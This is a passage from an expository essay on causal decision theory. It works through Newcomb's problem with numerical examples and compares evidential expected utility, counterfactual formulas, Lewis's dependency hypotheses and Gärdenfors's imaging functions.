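# How agents model the effects of their own actions: dependency hypotheses, imaging functions, and deliberation inside the model

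## What an agent needs to estimate before it acts

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. On the standard account, the agent estimates, for each option, how probable the various outcomes are if it takes that option, and averages their values weighted by those probabilities. The best option is the one with the highest average. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the "if". The agent takes only one option, so many of its estimates concern things that never happen, and philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about what kind of probability such an estimate should be.

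Causal decision theory holds that the agent's estimate should track what the act would bring about. Two formal devices for this come from David Lewis. Dependency hypotheses divide the possibilities by what depends on the act. Imaging, which Peter Gärdenfors later generalised, moves probability to worlds where the agent performs the act. Both avoid a fault that causal theorists find in an older and simpler theory.

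All sides in this dispute agree that the probabilities an agent uses must vary with the option it is considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who decides not to study for an exam because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The older theory corrects him with conditional probability. He should weigh passing by its probability given that he studies, and then by its probability given that he does not. This works for the exam, but conditional probability also reflects events that are signs of an outcome without causing it. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

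### Worlds, options and credence

A possible world is a complete way things could be, specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. An option, A, is the proposition that the agent performs a certain act that is open to it.

It is hard to define which options are open to an agent. Lewis counts a proposition as an option if the agent can make it true at will but cannot make anything more specific true at will. Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that nothing passes this test. By raising his hand, someone can also make it true that his hand is up and Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which is more specific than his hand being up. The natural repair is to separate what the agent settles by acting from what merely happens to be true alongside the act, but that distinction already requires a notion of influence. In most examples,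 the options are clear enough that this dispute doesn't matter.

The agent's credence, C, is its degree of belief. It gives each world a number, and the numbers sum to 1. The credence of a proposition is the total over its worlds. Conditional credence, C(X | A), is the share of A's credence that lies on worlds where X is also true:

C(X | A) = C(X and A) / C(A), provided C(A) is above zero.

Finally, each world w has a value, V(w), which measures how good the agent takes that world to be.

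### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to the case that divides the theories, which came from the physicist William Newcomb. A being with an outstanding record of predicting people's choices, including the agent's, has set out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; if it predicted that the agent would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The being has already made its prediction, and the agent knows all of this.

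Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is 90% reliable and has no idea yet which way it will choose. It cares only about money and values every dollar equally. We can model its decision with four worlds.

| World | The agent takes | The predictor expected | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | one box | one box | 0.45 | $1,000,000 |
| w2 | one box | two boxes | 0.05 | $0 |
| w3 | two boxes | one box | 0.05 | $1,001,000 |
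| w4 | two boxes | two boxes | 0.45 | $1,000 |

The older theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed and which now goes by the name of evidential decision theory, ranks options by the average value of worlds, weighted by credence conditional on the option:

V(A) = Σ C(w | A) × V(w), summing over all worlds w.

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) distinguished an option's news value, which is how good it would be to learn that the agent takes it, from the quantity they thought an agent should maximise. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in one-boxing, including 0.45 in w1, so its credence conditional on one-boxing is 0.9 in w1 and 0.1 in w2. Conditional on two-boxing, its credence is 0.9 in w4 and 0.1 in w3.

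V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin, and with these prizes it would win with any predictor that is more than 50.05% reliable.

Yet taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever prediction the being made, so two-boxing "dominates". Causal theorists take this as decisive and argue that the $900,000 measures the wrong thing. Stalnaker (1980) gave the reason in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972. When the probability of a state given an act differs from its unconditional probability, the agent takes the act as evidence about the state, but need not think the act affects it. Choosing an act for the sake of such evidence is tampering with the evidence while knowing that the underlying facts will not change. Lewis (1988) called this a policy of "managing the news" in *Causal decision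 theory*, first published in 1981.

Stalnaker also accepted that an agent's choice is evidence about whether the million is there. After choosing, a two-boxer should bet that it is missing and a one-boxer that it is there. He argued that the two-boxer could have changed only the fair odds on that bet by choosing differently.

Evidential theorists reply that agents who take one box leave with $900,000 on average, while agents who take both leave with an average of $101,000. If rational choice is supposed to serve the agent's ends, it is odd that the supposedly rational choice leaves agents with less money. The argument gets stronger as the predictor becomes more accurate. If the predictor is certain to be right, the choice seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, among others, have defended one-boxing.

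Causal theorists reply that one-boxers and two-boxers faced different boxes. Most one-boxers had a full box, and every one of them would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. The predictor rewards a kind of agent, but two-boxing is still the better act once the reward is in place or withheld. Howard Sobel argued that this holds even when the prediction is certain to be accurate. Causal theorists can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that someone who expects to meet the predictor would be wise to turn himself into a one-boxer beforehand. Cultivating that disposition influences the prediction, which the act itself comes too late to do.

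The same pattern arises in cases less far-fetched than the being with the boxes, whenever a worse act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to promote. Two prisoners in separate cells may know that they think alike, so that each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate. But they have no contact, so neither one's choice affects the other's, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Medical cases have the same form when one underlying condition causes both a habit and a disease.

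### Would and will

If news value is the wrong average, the causal theorist has to supply the right one, and the first attempts relied on the grammatical difference between "will" and "would" conditionals. The course notes *Days 2-3* (Fusco and Mandelkern 2024) contrast two questions about Newcomb's problem, "What will happen if I take both boxes?" and "What would happen if I were to take both?" The answer to the first is that I will end up with less money, and the answer to the second is that I would end up with more. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) quotes a passage in which Lewis describes the dispute in these terms, with one-boxers moved by the indicative conditionals and two-boxers by the counterfactual ones.

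A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something else were true. Philosophers write "if A were the case, O would be the case" as A □→ O. In Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory, this is true at a world just when O is true at the nearest world where A is true, where "nearest" means most similar in the respects that matter. Lewis's theory also uses similarity, but it allows several worlds to tie for nearest, in which case O must be true at all of them.

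In w1, the agent takes one box and the million is there. What it would have got by taking both depends on which two-box world is nearer to w1. If w3 is nearer because the prediction is the same as in w1, the agent would have got $1,001,000. If w4 is nearer because the predictor is right in both worlds, it would have got $1,000. Ordinary English lets speakers use either similarity to decide which world is nearer.

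Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, illustrated this with a story from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is generous, would help. Each argument sounds right on its own. The first keeps the past fixed and supposes that Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks despite the quarrel. The second is a backtracking counterfactual, which lets the earlier causes of the supposed act differ to fit it.

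Lewis held that the first reading is the standard one and that people return to it as soon as nobody is arguing for the other. As evidence, he cited the clumsy phrasing that people tend to use when they backtrack ("there would *have to have been* no quarrel"). He made exceptions for cases such as time machines, and for the moments just before the supposed event, since a match a foot from the box cannot be striking it an instant later.

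Causal decision theory needs a slightly stronger form of the standard reading. A causal counterfactual holds fixed everything the act does not influence, including the past and, for example, what a twin is choosing at this moment in another cell. On that reading, the statements "if I took one box, the predictor would have expected it" and "if I took both, the predictor would have expected it" cannot both be true, however reliable the predictor, because there was only one prediction. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which argues for one-boxing, calls this doubtful as a claim about English but does not press the objection, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate which conditional they mean. That seems right, though whether agents ought to care about that conditional is a separate question.

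### The first causal formula

Stalnaker's proposal in the letter, which Gibbard and Harper worked out and made public, was to keep the weighted average and change the weights. Where the evidential theorist has the credence of an outcome given the act, the causal theorist puts the credence that the outcome would result if the agent acted:

U(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O), summing over the possible outcomes O.

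In Newcomb's problem, the conditional "if the agent took one box, it would get $1,000,000" is true at w1 and w3, the worlds where the million is in the box. The agent's credence in it is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The conditional "if the agent took both, it would get $1,001,000" is true at the same two worlds.

U(one-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

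Two-boxing averages exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever credence the agent gives to the million being there. The rule of maximising an average now agrees with dominance, as Stalnaker wanted.

The result depends on how the conditionals are read. Suppose they backtrack, so that the prediction shifts with the act and whether the predictor is right stays fixed. Then "if the agent took one box, it would get $1,000,000" is true at w1 and w4, which together have a credence of 0.9. The same formula then gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, which are exactly the news values.

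Stalnaker thought the formula's main merit was in handling mixed cases. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic tendency to cancer goes along with a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. To use invented figures, suppose 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers get cancer whichever explanation is true, and his own choice is no evidence about which one is. His credence that he will get cancer is then 16 percentage points higher conditional on smoking than conditional on not smoking. But smoking would raise his risk by 16 points if the causal explanation is true and not at all if the genetic one is. So his credence that he would get cancer if he smoked is only 8 points higher than his credence that he would get it if he did not.

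All this assumes that for every option and every world, there is one particular outcome that would come about if the agent took that option. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, calls this assumption counterfactual determinacy. The boxes satisfy it because their contents are already in place, but a coin toss may not, since there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

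A fair coin has an objective chance of one half of landing heads, and this chance is a fact about the world rather than a measure of anyone's ignorance. The agent's credence of 0.5 in the million does reflect ignorance, since the money is either there or not. Lewis's Principal Principle connects chance and credence. In the introduction to *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis gives a rough version, that anyone certain that a coin is fair must give equal credence to heads and tails. Stated more exactly, if the agent knows that the present chance of X is x, its credence in X should be x, unless it has what Lewis called inadmissible evidence. The usual example of such evidence is news from the future. Someone who trusts a time traveller's report that the coin lands heads should not keep a credence of one half.

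Now let the agent consider paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. It would lose $99 or $100, and by the Principal Principle it should expect to lose $99.50. But suppose the agent never takes the bet and nobody tosses the coin. How would it have landed? If there is no fact of the matter, then "if the agent took the bet, it would lose $99" is false, and so is "if the agent took the bet, it would lose $100". Gallow supposes that both are false at every world. The agent's credence in each is then zero, and the formula yields

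U(bet) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0,

which is the value of declining. A sure loss of at least $99 comes out as good as keeping the money. The weights in an average ought to sum to 1, and these sum to 0.

Stalnaker softened the point about coins by allowing that one may accept that the coin would have landed either heads or tails while denying that either part of that statement is true by itself. Gallow observes that this does not solve the formula's problem, because using the formula requires a credence for each part. Lewis held that there is no fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, but that it is a fact that heads would have had a chance of one half if someone had tossed it.

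## Lewis's method: dividing the possibilities by what depends on the act

Lewis's 1981 theory relies only on facts about chances like that one. The agent divides the possible worlds by how the things it cares about depend on what it does, then averages over the divisions.

Lewis called each division a dependency hypothesis, K. It is a "maximally specific proposition" about whether and how each thing the agent cares about depends causally on its present act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cares only about money, so a dependency hypothesis specifies how much the agent would get by taking the opaque box alone and by taking both boxes. The agent takes two of these hypotheses seriously. In one, the opaque box contains $1,000,000, so the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking it alone and $1,001,000 by taking both. In the other, the opaque box is empty, so the agent would get nothing by taking it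 alone and $1,000 by taking both.

Exactly one dependency hypothesis holds at each world, as Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Letters from Long Ago*. So the hypotheses sort the worlds into cells that don't overlap and leave nothing out, which is what philosophers mean by a partition. The agent usually doesn't know which cell it is in. Lewis therefore defined an option's causal expected utility as an average over all of them:

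U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A and K), summing over the dependency hypotheses K.

V(A and K) is the news value of option A and hypothesis K together. It is the average value of the worlds where the agent does A and K is true, weighted by the agent's credence in each world conditional on A and K.

### Working through the formula

To use the formula, the agent first sorts the worlds into cells. In the four-world model of Newcomb's problem, one cell contains w1 and w3, where the million is in the box, and the other contains w2 and w4, where the box is empty. The agent then gives each cell its unconditional credence, which is the total credence of all the cell's worlds, whatever the agent does in them. Finally, within each cell, it averages the values of the worlds where it performs the act being evaluated.

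| Cell | Worlds | Credence | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The million is there | w1, w3 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The box is empty | w2, w4 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 | $0 | $1,000 |

Weighted by the credences of the cells, one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, just as they did under Gibbard and Harper's formula. The averaging inside the cells was trivial, because each cell has just one world for each option. It does more when some luck remains after the dependency hypothesis is settled, as in the $100 bet on a coin. There the agent is sure of a single hypothesis, that heads would have a chance of one half if it took the bet. Among the worlds where it takes the bet, half the credence lies on heads and half on tails, so

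U(bet) = 1 × (0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100)) = −$99.50.

Declining is worth $0, and the agent rightly declines. It never had to form a credence about how the coin would have landed.

### The one change from news value

Evidential theorists can use the same cells. For any partition at all, the probability axioms guarantee that

V(A) = Σ C(K | A) × V(A and K).

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, derives the causal formula from the evidential one by replacing the conditional credence C(K | A) with the unconditional credence C(K). The two theories therefore give each option the same value within a cell and differ only in how much weight they give the cell. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist gives the full-box cell a weight of 0.9 when evaluating one-boxing and 0.1 when evaluating two-boxing. Lewis gives it 0.5 both times, because taking one box is evidence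 that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there.

If the act provides no evidence about which cell is actual, C(K | A) equals C(K) and the two formulas agree. This is normally the case, so the older theory's recommendations are usually good.

Armendt's numerical example uses a story associated with the statistician R. A. Fisher, in which a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 units and cancer at −1,000. Its credence that it has the gene is much higher conditional on smoking than on refraining, so the news value is about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining. So under the simple form of evidential theory, the agent should give up a harmless pleasure.

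The possibilities can be divided into two cells, one in which the agent has the gene and one in which it doesn't. The agent's credence that it will get cancer is 0.845 in the first cell and 0.155 in the second, whether or not it smokes. Smoking only makes the pleasure more likely, by 90 percentage points, so it is better by 1.8 units in each cell. It is therefore better by 1.8 units overall, whatever the agent's credence that it has the gene. The 478-unit advantage of refraining came entirely from the weights.

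### Cells that bring back the news value

News value is the same whichever partition the agent uses to calculate it, but Lewis's U is not. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem divides the worlds by whether the prediction is correct. It is correct at w1 and w4, which have a total credence of 0.9, and incorrect at w2 and w3, which have a total of 0.1. With these cells, the formula gives

U(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

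U(two-box) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

These are exactly the news values, and the recommendation has flipped.

This division fails because the agent can influence whether the prediction is correct. Suppose the agent is at w1, where the being expected one box and the agent takes one box. If the agent had taken both, the being would still have expected one box and would have been wrong, so the agent would have been at w3, in the other cell. The agent cannot change the prediction but can make it true or false by acting. "The prediction is correct" therefore cannot be a dependency hypothesis, because its truth depends on the act.

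This is easy to miss because correctness is *statistically* independent of the act. The agent's credence that the prediction is correct is 0.9, and it is still 0.9 conditional on taking one box and conditional on taking both. With these cells, C(K | A) equals C(K), so replacing one with the other changes nothing and the formula gives the news values again. The reverse holds for the contents of the box, which are correlated with the act but not influenced by it. Lewis's formula requires cells that are causally independent of the act, whether or not they are statistically independent of it.

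Causal independence still doesn't guarantee the right answer, because the cells may be too coarse. Stalnaker's smoker from the previous section, for example, thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that an inherited tendency explains the link. Suppose that, if the genetic explanation is true, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the tendency, and 22% of people with it get cancer, compared with 2% of people without it. These figures give the earlier cancer rates of 20% for smokers and 4% for non-smokers. The man thinks he is as likely to smoke as not, so if the genetic explanation is true, he has an even chance of having the tendency.

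| Cell | Credence | Risk of cancer if he smokes | Risk if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | 0.50 | 20% | 4% |
| Genetic explanation, and he has the tendency | 0.25 | 22% | 22% |
| Genetic explanation, and he lacks the tendency | 0.25 | 2% | 2% |

Weighting by these credences gives him a risk of 16% if he smokes and 8% if he doesn't. Stalnaker's method gave the same difference of 8 percentage points.

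But suppose he had merged the two genetic cells into one. He would then have two cells, one for each explanation, and he has no influence over which explanation is true. Inside the merged cell, smoking would still be evidence of the tendency. His risk in that cell would be 20% conditional on smoking and 4% conditional on not smoking. The overall figures would also be 20% and 4%, the purely evidential figures. In the extreme case, the agent puts every world into a single cell with a credence of 1, and U(A) equals V(A).

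This is why Lewis asked for *maximally* specific hypotheses. A relevant fact left out of the cells can distort the averages inside them if the agent's act is evidence about that fact. Armendt advises an agent who is unsure of the causal story to list the candidate stories, find the factors that each one puts beyond the agent's influence, and combine each story with its factors to form the cells. The table above does this for the smoker. Lewis's theory works only once someone has specified suitable cells. *Decision theory and partition dependence* observes that James Joyce later built a causal theory in which the choice of partition makes no difference.

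### What the cells must be like

Besides being specific enough, Lewis's cells have to meet four requirements.

The dependency hypotheses must form a partition, so that their weights sum to 1. If two cells overlapped, the agent would count some worlds twice. If the cells left some worlds out, it would ignore those worlds, as happened with the counterfactual formula in the coin bet.

The act must not influence which cell is actual. If it did, the unconditional credence would be the wrong weight, because it would ignore part of what the act does. Lewis's definition is meant to rule out this influence. If an agent could change, by acting, how the things it cares about depend on its acts, that would itself be a fact about how those things depend on its acts, so a maximally specific hypothesis would already include it.

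Each cell must also contain worlds where the agent takes each option, because a dependency hypothesis concerns what would happen under every option, including those the agent will reject. The agent therefore cannot divide the worlds too finely. If w1 were a cell on its own, the agent could not evaluate two-boxing there, because it takes only one box at w1. Cells that specify the laws of nature and the whole of the past have a similar problem if the laws and the past determine what the agent does.

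Finally, the agent must give positive credence to every combination of an option and a cell, because calculating V(A and K) requires dividing by C(A and K). Rabinowicz points out that this only needs to hold for cells that themselves have positive credence. A combination that is possible still fails the requirement if the agent gives it zero credence.

Lewis defended it by objecting to absolute certainty, which he argued is a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what". An agent that learns by conditionalizing can never raise a credence of zero, because conditionalizing only rescales the credences it already has, and zero rescaled is still zero. An agent that starts out certain that the predictor never errs will therefore remain certain after watching it err a hundred times.

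This is still a substantial restriction. Many people tell Newcomb's story with an infallible predictor. If the agent is certain that the predictor is infallible, w2 and w3 have zero credence, so the values of taking one box when it is empty and of taking both when it is full are undefined. Lewis's formula then can't compare the two acts. If the agent allows even a one in a billion chance of error, the formula works again, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. It seems reasonable to tell people not to be certain about predictors. But an agent's certainty about its own choice would leave the same gap in the formula, and it is less obvious that an agent should never have that certainty.

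### Building the cells from counterfactuals about chances

So far, the definition relies on causal dependence without explaining it. Lewis went on to say that dependency hypotheses consist of counterfactuals.

The construction is simplest when there is always a fact about which outcome each option would bring about. A dependency hypothesis is then a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each option, such as "if the agent took one box, it would get $1,000,000" and "if the agent took both, it would get $1,001,000". With these hypotheses as the cells, and with outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about, Lewis's formula must agree with Gibbard and Harper's. For any option A and outcome O, the cells that include the counterfactual A □→ O have total credence C(A □→ O), because together they contain exactly the worlds where it is true. Within each of those cells, if the agent does A,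 the outcome is O, so V(A and K) equals V(O). Summing C(K) × V(A and K) over these cells therefore gives C(A □→ O) × V(O), and adding up the results for every outcome gives Gibbard and Harper's formula.

Since Lewis denied that there is always such a fact, he replaced the outcomes with chances. A "probabilistic full pattern" contains one counterfactual for each option, giving the chances that the relevant states would have, at the moment of choice, if the agent took that option. For example, Armendt describes a coin that the agent knows to be biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails. Suppose someone will toss it only if the agent accepts a bet that wins $30 on heads and loses $30 on tails. On one pattern, heads would have a 2/3 chance if the agent accepted, and on the other, a 1/3 chance. On both, no one would toss the coin if the agent declined.

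V(bet and biased to heads) = 2/3 × $30 + 1/3 × (−$30) = $10

V(bet and biased to tails) = 1/3 × $30 + 2/3 × (−$30) = −$10

If the agent thinks the two biases are equally likely, the bet is worth $0 to it. Its overall credence in heads, given that it bets, is 1/2, although it is sure that the chance of heads is not 1/2. Dividing the possibilities into cells separates the agent's uncertainty about the coin's bias from the randomness of the toss.

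The states in a pattern have to be detailed enough. Lewis called a set of states S *rich* if, once we know the option and the state, learning the dependency hypothesis as well tells us nothing more about what the agent cares about. In symbols, V(A and S and K) = V(A and S). Averaging over the states within a cell then gives

V(A and K) = Σ C(S | A and K) × V(A and S), summing over the states S.

If the agent follows the Principal Principle and has no inadmissible evidence, C(S | A and K) is the chance that S would have, according to K, if the agent did A. The agent therefore weights the possible results within each cell by their chances, and weights the cells by its credence in them.

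Lewis claimed that the conjunction of any probabilistic full pattern is a dependency hypothesis. He also accepted the converse, that every dependency hypothesis is one of these conjunctions, but "not without misgivings". He noted that this committed him to a special case of conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and O, either O would be true if A were, or O would be false if A were. Lewis rejected the general principle, but he now needed every option to have a single set of chances that would obtain if the agent took it. Gallow thinks this is the source of Lewis's misgivings.

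An agent may be able to decide to throw a dart but not control the exact angle of its hand, which affects the chance of hitting the bullseye. If the agent never throws, there may be no fact about which angle it would have used, and so no fact about what the chance would have been. No probabilistic full pattern would then be true at that world, so the cells would leave that world out and the weights would no longer sum to 1.

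Lewis's main thesis was that agents should maximise expected utility calculated with dependency hypotheses. He called his analysis of those hypotheses in terms of counterfactuals about chances a subsidiary thesis. Someone can accept the main thesis and reject the analysis, but they will then need another account of what dependency hypotheses are.

### Skyrms's cells

Brian Skyrms, another founder of causal decision theory, offered one. He used the same formula, but his cells are maximally specific propositions about the factors that the agent can't influence when it decides and that are causally relevant to the results of its acts. In Newcomb's problem, one of Lewis's cells is a pair of conditionals about what each choice would bring, and the corresponding cell for Skyrms is the proposition that the million is in the box. Both cells contain w1 and w3.

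Lewis took ordinary counterfactuals for granted, on their standard reading, and built the cells out of them. Skyrms distrusted counterfactuals because they are ambiguous. To avoid "unanalyzed counterfactual machinery", he started with influence, causal relevance and chance, and used them to define the counterfactuals he needed. On his definition, "if I did A, the chance of O would be x" is true exactly when A, together with the factors outside my influence, determines a chance of x for O. The story of Jim and Jack suggests that he was right to be wary of ordinary usage, but his approach requires the agent to know already what it can and cannot influence.

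Gallow describes a third option, from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which each cell is a maximally specific way for things to be that doesn't counterfactually depend on the choice. Gallow reconstructs each cell as the strongest proposition that would be true whatever the agent chose. Like Skyrms, Hedden builds his cells from what stays fixed, but he uses counterfactuals to define what stays fixed.

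These differences need not affect any decision. Suppose one author uses a cell K that another divides into two smaller cells, k1 and k2. Suppose also that under both schemes, the cell and the option together determine the chances of everything the agent cares about, and the agent's credences follow those chances. The worlds in k1 where the agent does A are also worlds in K where it does A, so they have the chances that K and A determine. The same is true of k2. So V(A and k1), V(A and k2) and V(A and K) are equal, and splitting K doesn't change the total. Gallow proves the general result.

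This test lets the agent check whether it has divided the worlds finely enough. The smoker's merged cell fails because, given the genetic explanation and the decision to smoke, his chance of cancer could still be either 22% or 2%. The agent still needs the ban on influence, because "The prediction is correct" passes the test. Together with the choice, it determines exactly how much money the agent gets.

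Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, then a young supporter of the theory, found this too ecumenical and wrote a paper disputing Lewis's comparison with Sobel, though not the one with Skyrms. According to Armendt, Lewis himself objected to Skyrms's description of the cells unless it was read broadly enough to make them equivalent to Lewis's own.

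All these versions need causal judgements, or counterfactual judgements that serve the same purpose, before the calculation can begin. The evidential theory needs neither, which the lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* count as a point in its favour, citing Bertrand Russell's wish to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, points out that probabilistic theories of causation also have to eliminate spurious correlations, and that they do it in the same way, by conditionalizing on the cells of a carefully chosen partition.

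Ellery Eells, who defended the evidential theory, turned this into an objection to Skyrms. To find the right cells, the agent has to understand what it means for a state to be outside its influence and for a factor to be causally relevant, and Eells thought this was too much to ask, even in a theory of ideal choice. Armendt replied that the agent's own preferences can show which partitions are suitable. He stated sufficient conditions for a suitable partition without mentioning causes, using conditional preferences, which rank things under a hypothesis. For example, someone might rank having medical insurance under the hypothesis that they are seriously ill in hospital. The agent's causal beliefs still matter because they shape its preferences, but they don't have to be true, and the agent doesn't need a theory of causation. A smoker who wrongly believes that cigarettes are harmless should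 use cells in which they are harmless, and his mistake is about medicine rather than about how to choose.

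## Gärdenfors's method: moving probability to worlds where the act is done

To use Lewis's cells, the agent must make causal judgements before it can calculate anything. Imaging requires the same judgements but applies them one world at a time. For each world, the agent judges which world would result if it performed the act, and moves the first world's credence to the second. The agent then uses these new credences, called imaged credences, as weights to average the values of the worlds.

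Lewis published the idea of imaging five years before his theory of dependency hypotheses, in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), a paper about conditionals rather than choice. He proved that no reading of "if A, then O" has a credence that always equals the conditional credence C(O | A), though several philosophers had hoped to find one. If there were such a reading, A could never raise or lower the credence of O without settling whether O was true. He then showed that the credence in Stalnaker's conditional "if A, then O" equals the credence O has after imaging on A.

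### One nearest world

The original version, sharp imaging, assumes that for every world and every option A, there is exactly one nearest world where the agent does A (an A-world). To image on A, the agent moves all of each world's credence to its nearest A-world. An A-world is nearest to itself, so it keeps its credence and may gain more. Worlds that aren't A-worlds end up with zero credence, and the total is still 1.

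In Newcomb's problem, the nearest world where the agent makes the other choice is the one with the same prediction. Imaging on one-boxing therefore moves the credence of w3 to w1 and the credence of w4 to w2. The table compares the results with ordinary conditional credence.

| World | Original credence | Imaged on one-boxing | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on two-boxing | Conditional on two-boxing |
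|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: one box, million there | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| w2: one box, empty | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| w3: two boxes, million there | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| w4: two boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With the imaged credences as weights, one-boxing averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. These figures necessarily match those from Gibbard and Harper's formula. On Stalnaker's theory, "if the agent did A, O would result" is true at exactly those worlds whose nearest A-world is an O-world. Imaging on A moves the credence of exactly those worlds to O-worlds, so the imaged credence in O equals the original credence in the conditional.

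Imaging also works in a case where Lewis's later formula gives no answer. Suppose the agent is certain that the predictor never errs, so that w1 and w4 have a credence of 0.5 each and the other two worlds have none. Imaging on two-boxing moves the 0.5 at w1 to w3 and leaves the 0.5 at w4 in place. Two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead. The calculation never divides by the credence of w3, which is zero. For the same reason, as Eva and Hartmann (2017) observe in *Imaging Uncertainty*, someone can image on a proposition they know to be false, although they cannot condition on it.

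### Two senses of a minimal change

Conditioning and imaging both make A certain, and Lewis held that each does so with the smallest possible change, though they leave different things unchanged.

Conditioning on A preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the worlds where A is true. In the table, w1 is nine times as probable as w2 both before and after the agent conditions on one-boxing. Imaging makes the two equally probable, but it involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds". We can picture conditioning as spreading the credence of each two-box world over w1 and w2 in the ratio of nine to one. This moves 0.405 of credence from w4, where the box is empty, to w1, where the box is full, even though the agent doesn't believe that anything it does now could fill the box.

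*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022) describes conditioning as a global change and imaging as a local one. Conditioning yields the credence function most similar overall to the old one, while imaging replaces each world separately with the closest one where the supposition is true. The paper illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since we are sure that somebody shot him. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. Conditioning models the first kind of supposition and imaging the second, which matches the earlier contrast between "will" and "would" conditionals.

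### Several nearest worlds

Sharp imaging fails for the same reason as the counterfactual formula, because there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Suppose an agent can accept a bet that wins $30 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $30 if it lands tails. Someone will toss the coin only if the agent accepts. The agent will probably decline, and its credences are:

- accept and heads: 0.1
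- accept and tails: 0.1
- decline, with no toss: 0.8

To evaluate accepting, the agent has to move its 0.8 credence in declining to the accepting worlds. Sharp imaging requires it to pick one of the two as the nearest. If it picks the heads world, its imaged credence in heads is 0.9 and the bet looks worth $24; if it picks the tails world, these become 0.1 and −$24. Neither credence is reasonable for a fair coin, and both move further from 0.5 as the agent becomes less likely to accept. At a credence of 0.98 in declining, imaged credence in heads would be 0.99 or 0.01.

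The obvious remedy is to split the 0.8 evenly. Imaged credence in heads is then 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the bet is worth nothing, as it should be. Gärdenfors (1982), in *Imaging and conditionalization*, generalised imaging to allow such splits, and Lewis, who had seen the work in manuscript, adopted the idea in his 1981 paper. A general imaging function specifies, for every world w and option A, what share of w's credence goes to each world v. Call this share I(w, A, v). The shares for a given w and A sum to 1, and only worlds where the agent does A receive anything. The imaged credence of v is everything that arrives there:

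C_A(v) = Σ C(w) × I(w, A, v), summing over all worlds w.

Sharp imaging is the special case in which every share is either 1 or 0.

### The averaging theorem

Gärdenfors also proved that the general imaging rules are exactly the rules for revising credence that commute with averaging. Suppose we want to average several people's credences and also revise them on the supposition that A is true. We could average first and then revise the average, or revise each person's credences first and then average the results with the same weights. A rule commutes with averaging if both orders always give the same result.

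Imaging commutes with averaging because, in the formula above, each C(w) appears once, multiplied by a share that doesn't depend on anyone's credence. If we average the credences that go in, we average the ones that come out. The converse holds when there are finitely many worlds. Any credence function C is then an average of functions that are each certain of a single world, and the weight on the one certain of w is C(w). A rule that commutes with averaging must therefore give the same result as revising each of these functions separately and averaging the results with the same weights. Whatever the rule returns for someone certain of w is the distribution of w's shares, so the rule is an imaging rule.

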